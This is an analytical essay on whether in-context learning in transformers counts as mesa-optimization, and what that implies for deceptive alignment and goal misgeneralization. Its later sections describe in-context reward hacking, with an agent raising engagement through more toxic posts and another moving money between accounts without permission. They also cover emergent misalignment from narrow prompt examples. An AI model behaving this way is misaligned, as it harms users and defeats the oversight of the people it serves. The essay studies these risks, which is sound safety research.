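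Knowing that a model is a learned optimizer also helps less in predicting how it will generalize than one might expect. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search copes well with new situations because it works out an answer for each one. But von Oswald and colleagues' trained layer did worse on larger inputs because its step size was fixed. One could have predicted this failure from the step size, but not from the fact that the layer was an optimizer.

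Much of the concern in the 2019 paper is that a mesa-optimizer may competently pursue the wrong objective in a new setting. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Their main example is the human brain, which evolution produced but which pursues goals other than reproduction. Nobody has found an explicit objective function in the brain, so it might not meet their definition of a mesa-optimizer. Small networks without apparent search can also learn the wrong goal, such as going to the nearest key when the task is to open chests. The concern would therefore remain even if in-context learning didn't count as optimization.

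Showing that in-context learning is optimization would prove little about dangerous goals. The regression experiments are evidence against the claim that gradient descent is unlikely to find an internal optimizer because one would be too complicated or inefficient. But the optimizer found in those experiments minimizes the error of an implicit model on examples in its context, which does not require a preference for one state of the outside world over another.

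## What an in-context learner optimizes for, and why it matters for safety

The inner losses researchers have identified in transformers measure how well an implicit model fits data already in the context. Most worries about mesa-optimizers concern objectives that rank actions by their effects on the world. Training on stored text doesn't directly reward a network for having such an objective. But a model that only fits its context can still do harm, because people choose what goes into the context and the model's own outputs can become part of it.

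### Fitting data and seeking effects

A learner with a fitting objective picks the implicit model $\Phi$ that best matches its context:

$$\hat\Phi = \arg\min_{\Phi}\, L(\Phi;\ \text{context}).$$

The context is already there, so no output can change the score. A learner with a consequentialist objective instead picks the action $a$ with the best expected effects:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P(s \mid a,\ \text{context})\, u(s),$$

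where $s$ is a possible state of the world after the action and $u(s)$ is the value that the objective assigns to it.

An aim such as "predict accurately" could be either kind. Suppose a model forecasts whether a bank will fail, and the bank's customers read the forecast. If the model forecasts failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 90% of the time. If it forecasts survival, the bank survives 70% of the time. A model that picks the forecast most likely to come true will forecast failure, and so help cause it. A model with a fitting objective estimates how often similar banks failed in the past, without comparing the effects of its forecasts.

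Pretraining on stored text doesn't reward a model for influencing the text it predicts, because that text already exists and predictions can't change it. Reinforcement learning does reward influence, because the model's actions affect its reward. A pretrained model might still become capable of consequentialist reasoning, since predicting what people write sometimes requires working out what they plan to do.

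### How the inner loss relates to the outer loss

In the experiments on dynamical systems, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to minimize the expected squared error of the next token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert e_{t+1} - f_t(e_{1:t}, \theta)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $f_t$ is the prediction from the tokens $e_1, \dots, e_t$. The inner loss in their account, $\sum_{t'} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$, is also a squared next-token error. But it covers only transitions that the network has already seen in one sequence, while the outer loss covers predictions of tokens still to come, averaged over many sequences.

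A learner can therefore have a perfect inner loss and still predict badly. Suppose the true rule leaves a state unchanged apart from noise, and the noise turns a 1 into a 3. An implicit weight of 3 fits this transition exactly but predicts 9 for the next state, whose expected value is 3. With a penalty on large weights ($\lambda = 1$), the best weight is 1.5 and the prediction is 4.5. The outer training loss contains no such penalty, but adding one to the inner loss improves the outer loss, so a learner can do better on the training loss by optimizing a different inner objective.

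Training also affects the inner learner's starting point. To match their single-layer networks as closely as possible, von Oswald and colleagues had to fit the implicit model's initial weights as well as the step size. They compare this to model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a network's starting weights so that it can learn a new task in a few gradient steps.

The two losses have the same form, but this doesn't show that the outer loss generally determines the inner one. The researchers chose squared error for training because it is standard for continuous outputs. It also suits the inner problem, because least squares gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the dynamics for a fully observed linear system of this kind. Linear attention also computes the squared-error update naturally. To separate these causes, researchers could train more flexible networks with a different outer loss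 and see whether the inner loss changes too. In language models, the outer loss is cross-entropy, and nobody has identified an inner loss to compare with it.

Even a nearly exact description of a network may leave its objective unclear. For deep linear-attention networks, von Oswald and colleagues found a formula that could replace the 3,200 numbers in each attention head with 16, almost without loss. They still found the formula hard to interpret as optimization, so they used probes to study what the layers were doing.

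### What the regression results imply

The inner loss in the first paper by von Oswald and colleagues is a regression loss. The paper prompted an argument about safety in the forum discussion where nostalgebraist had objected to calling the networks optimizers. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) considered the paper strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another commenter replied that this was true only in a technical sense. Much of the danger usually attributed to optimizers comes from instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as money, influence or continued operation. Only objectives that depend on what happens in the world have this tendency. Money wouldn't help a program minimize $(x^2-2)^2$, for example, and most functions are safe to optimize.

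Lawrence Chan objected to defining optimizers as power-seeking, since gradient descent would then not count as one. He agreed that the paper gave no direct evidence of power-seeking agents inside transformers, but thought it should change the minds of people who believed neural networks couldn't contain an optimizer.

A further comment in the same exchange agreed that these networks only improve the fit of an internal representation, but argued that the results still matter to the debate about deceptive alignment, the worry that a model could behave well in training in order to pursue a different objective later. The regression networks weaken one reason for dismissing that worry, the belief that training would never favour an internal optimizer. They don't affect the argument that training may favour optimizers that fit data over ones that try to bring about effects.

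Both sides' claims are correct, but the results leave more doubt than they might seem to. Attention can take a gradient step on squared error with one multiplication of keys, queries and values, so training finds this optimizer easily. A consequentialist search has to represent possible actions, predict their results and rank those results, and no similar identity makes that easy. But a large language model may already have learned to do much of this from text about people's plans. How little training would have to add is an open empirical question, and experiments on regression networks can't settle it.

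### A fitting objective on unsuitable data

An inner loss that worked well in training can make a network's predictions worse when the data change. The transformers trained on dynamical systems treat every pair of neighbouring tokens as a transition, so they also learn from the unrelated pairs between demonstrations. Take the rule $y = 2x$, the demonstrations $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$, and the query 2. The prompt is 1, 2, 3, 6, 2, and the inner loss includes the transitions 2 to 3 and 6 to 2, which don't follow the rule, as well as 1 to 2 and 3 to 6, which do.

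| Implicit weight | Inner loss | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|
| 2, the correct rule | 50.5 | 4 |
| 0.76, the best fit | 12.1 | 1.52 |

The correct rule has the higher loss, because it predicts 12 where the prompt has 2. A better optimizer would only reach the wrong answer more reliably. The remedy is to change how the data enter the inner loss, which von Oswald and colleagues did with a trained separator token.

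The network's error resembles goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an objective that matched the intended one only in training. The error produces only a bad estimate, because the objective still concerns data in the prompt. Agents that act on their surroundings could make a similar mistake with larger effects.

### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to imitate agents that were themselves learning, in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They first trained ordinary reinforcement-learning agents on many related tasks and saved their histories, from early failures to later successes. The transformer then learned to predict the next action in these histories:

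$$-\sum_t \ln p_\theta(a_t \mid \text{earlier states, actions and rewards, and the current state}).$$

In new tasks, the transformer chose the actions while the environment supplied states and rewards. It earned more reward from one episode to the next even though its weights were frozen, and the paper reports that the transformer could learn from less experience than the agents it had imitated.

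Reward appears in the transformer's input, but the training loss measures only how well it predicts recorded actions. If the network contains an objective of getting reward, that objective differs in kind from the loss that produced it. Training the transformer to imitate a learner would then have created a second learner with a goal in its environment.

However, a much simpler rule could explain some of the results. In one environment, Dark Room, an agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid for 20 steps per episode and receives a reward for reaching a goal it can't see. There are only 81 tasks, one for each goal position, and the goal stays in the same place across episodes. A network only needs to wander until it finds the reward and then return to that square in every later episode, so it doesn't need a general procedure for balancing exploration against reward.

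Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer on expert demonstrations alone, and it did not learn to improve in this way, so the histories of failure and improvement mattered. But this doesn't rule out the simpler rule, because expert demonstrations never show an agent searching for the goal or responding to a missing reward. Another environment, Watermaze, uses images and is a stronger test than a small grid, but its goal also stays in one place. Better evidence would be a transformer that trained only on finding positions and then learned a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to open boxes.

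In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) changed the training target. They trained a transformer to predict the best action in a given state from a record of interactions with the task. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such a model acts like posterior sampling, which draws one possible task in proportion to its posterior probability and then acts optimally for that task. This extends the Bayesian account of prediction to actions. It also shows how reward-seeking behaviour can come from predicting what an optimal player would do, without the network comparing the consequences of different actions.

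These studies therefore show models acting in ways that get more reward, but they don't establish that the models have a consequentialist inner objective. The models are still trained with prediction losses, but the data record actions taken for reward, and in deployment the models' predictions become actions.

### Feedback through the context

Olsson and colleagues warned in 2022 that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long context. They also saw in-context learning as an obvious way that hidden optimization could happen at test time in the future, whether or not it already did. Later experiments with language models support the warning about behaviour, though they don't reveal an inner optimizer.

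*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes models that cause harmful side effects while pursuing a stated or implied objective at test time. This can happen when a model's outputs affect the world and the results return to its context. The paper distinguishes two processes. In output refinement, the model repeatedly improves something it has written. For example, an agent asked to increase engagement on Twitter can retrieve its earlier posts and make them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. In policy refinement, the model changes its course of action after feedback. For example, if a payment fails because an account is short of money, an agent might move money from another account without permission.

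An objective of fitting patterns is enough to produce the first process. Suppose posts with provocation levels of 1, 2 and 3 got 10, 20 and 30 shares. A model that fits this pattern and is asked for a more popular post will propose level 4. It has correctly learned from its context that more provocative posts get more shares, and the request leads it to use that relation to choose what to write. The loop works like the prompted optimizer of Yang and colleagues, except that the scores come from readers and don't measure harm.

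Pan and colleagues stress that tests on a fixed set of prompts miss such effects. If each round made posts 10% more toxic, a test of a single round would find a small change, but ten rounds would multiply toxicity by about 2.6. They recommend testing over more rounds, simulating more kinds of feedback loop and introducing unusual observations. Their experiments simulated the readers and the tools, so the results show how the problem can arise, but not how often it does in real deployments. The experiments also used models from 2024 or earlier, and the rates may differ for later models.

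### Misalignment from narrow examples

Demonstrations can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Researchers first found this effect in fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), Afonin and colleagues tested whether examples in a prompt could have a similar effect without changing the weights.

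Narrow examples in a prompt can lead a model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Across three datasets of such examples, three frontier models did so between 2% and 17% of the time with 64 examples, and up to 58% of the time with 256. The models were also prompted to reason step by step, and in 67.5% of the misaligned cases their written reasoning justified the harmful answer by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona.

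The argument from hidden sources could explain this, because bad advice on one subject is evidence about its author, and an author who is reckless on one subject is more likely to be reckless on others. But the simplest version of this explanation predicts too sharp a rise as examples are added. Suppose the odds of a reckless author start at one in 10 million and each example multiplies them by 1.25. After 64 examples the probability is about 14%, within the observed range, but after 256 it is practically 100%, far above the highest observed rate. Examples on the same subject may add less and less evidence about the author's general character, or they may support the rival explanation that the advice is bad only on that subject.

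The written reasoning gives some support to the persona account, but stated reasons may not reflect the computation behind a model's answer. The highest rates of misaligned answers also required hundreds of examples, which an ordinary user would be unlikely to supply by accident. At 64 examples, most answers were not misaligned. The experiment shows that context can change a model's apparent values as well as its skill at a task, and that this effect doesn't require internal search.

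### A bounded task with an open context

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues for thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks, rather than as a single agent with open-ended goals. A machine translation system, one of his examples, benefits from broad knowledge of the world, but its task is still to translate a text. Drexler also argues that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system without producing one that seeks reward when it is in use.

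An in-context learner on a bounded prediction task fits this description well. A company could give a model a glossary and some earlier translations, ask for a new one, and then close the session. Whatever the model inferred from these documents, including any mistakes, disappears with the context. If the inner procedure only fits an implicit model to the examples, it also doesn't optimize for how people use the translation. A long-term plan would have to persist between sessions, which this deployment doesn't allow.

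The weakness in this argument is that the limits come from the deployment, not the model. Whoever supplies the context sets the task, and the same frozen weights that translate a contract can run a social media account with instructions to maximize engagement. Developers can test a translation service before release, but they can't test every set of instructions, examples and results that may later enter the context. A short session can still cause harm, since a single unauthorized payment may be enough.

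The point about brief learning is weaker still when a long-running agent stores notes between sessions, because what the model learned can then outlast the original context. Errors can persist in the same way, so limits on a single session don't limit the whole chain of sessions. If each session independently has a 1% chance of saving a harmful instruction that later sessions follow, the chance of at least one such note after 100 sessions is about 63%.

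A safety case for such an agent therefore has to cover the software that stores its notes as well as the model. Operators can read and delete notes written in ordinary language, which is one safety advantage over changes to weights. To keep a long-running agent's task bounded, operators would have to control both what it saves and what they ask it to do.
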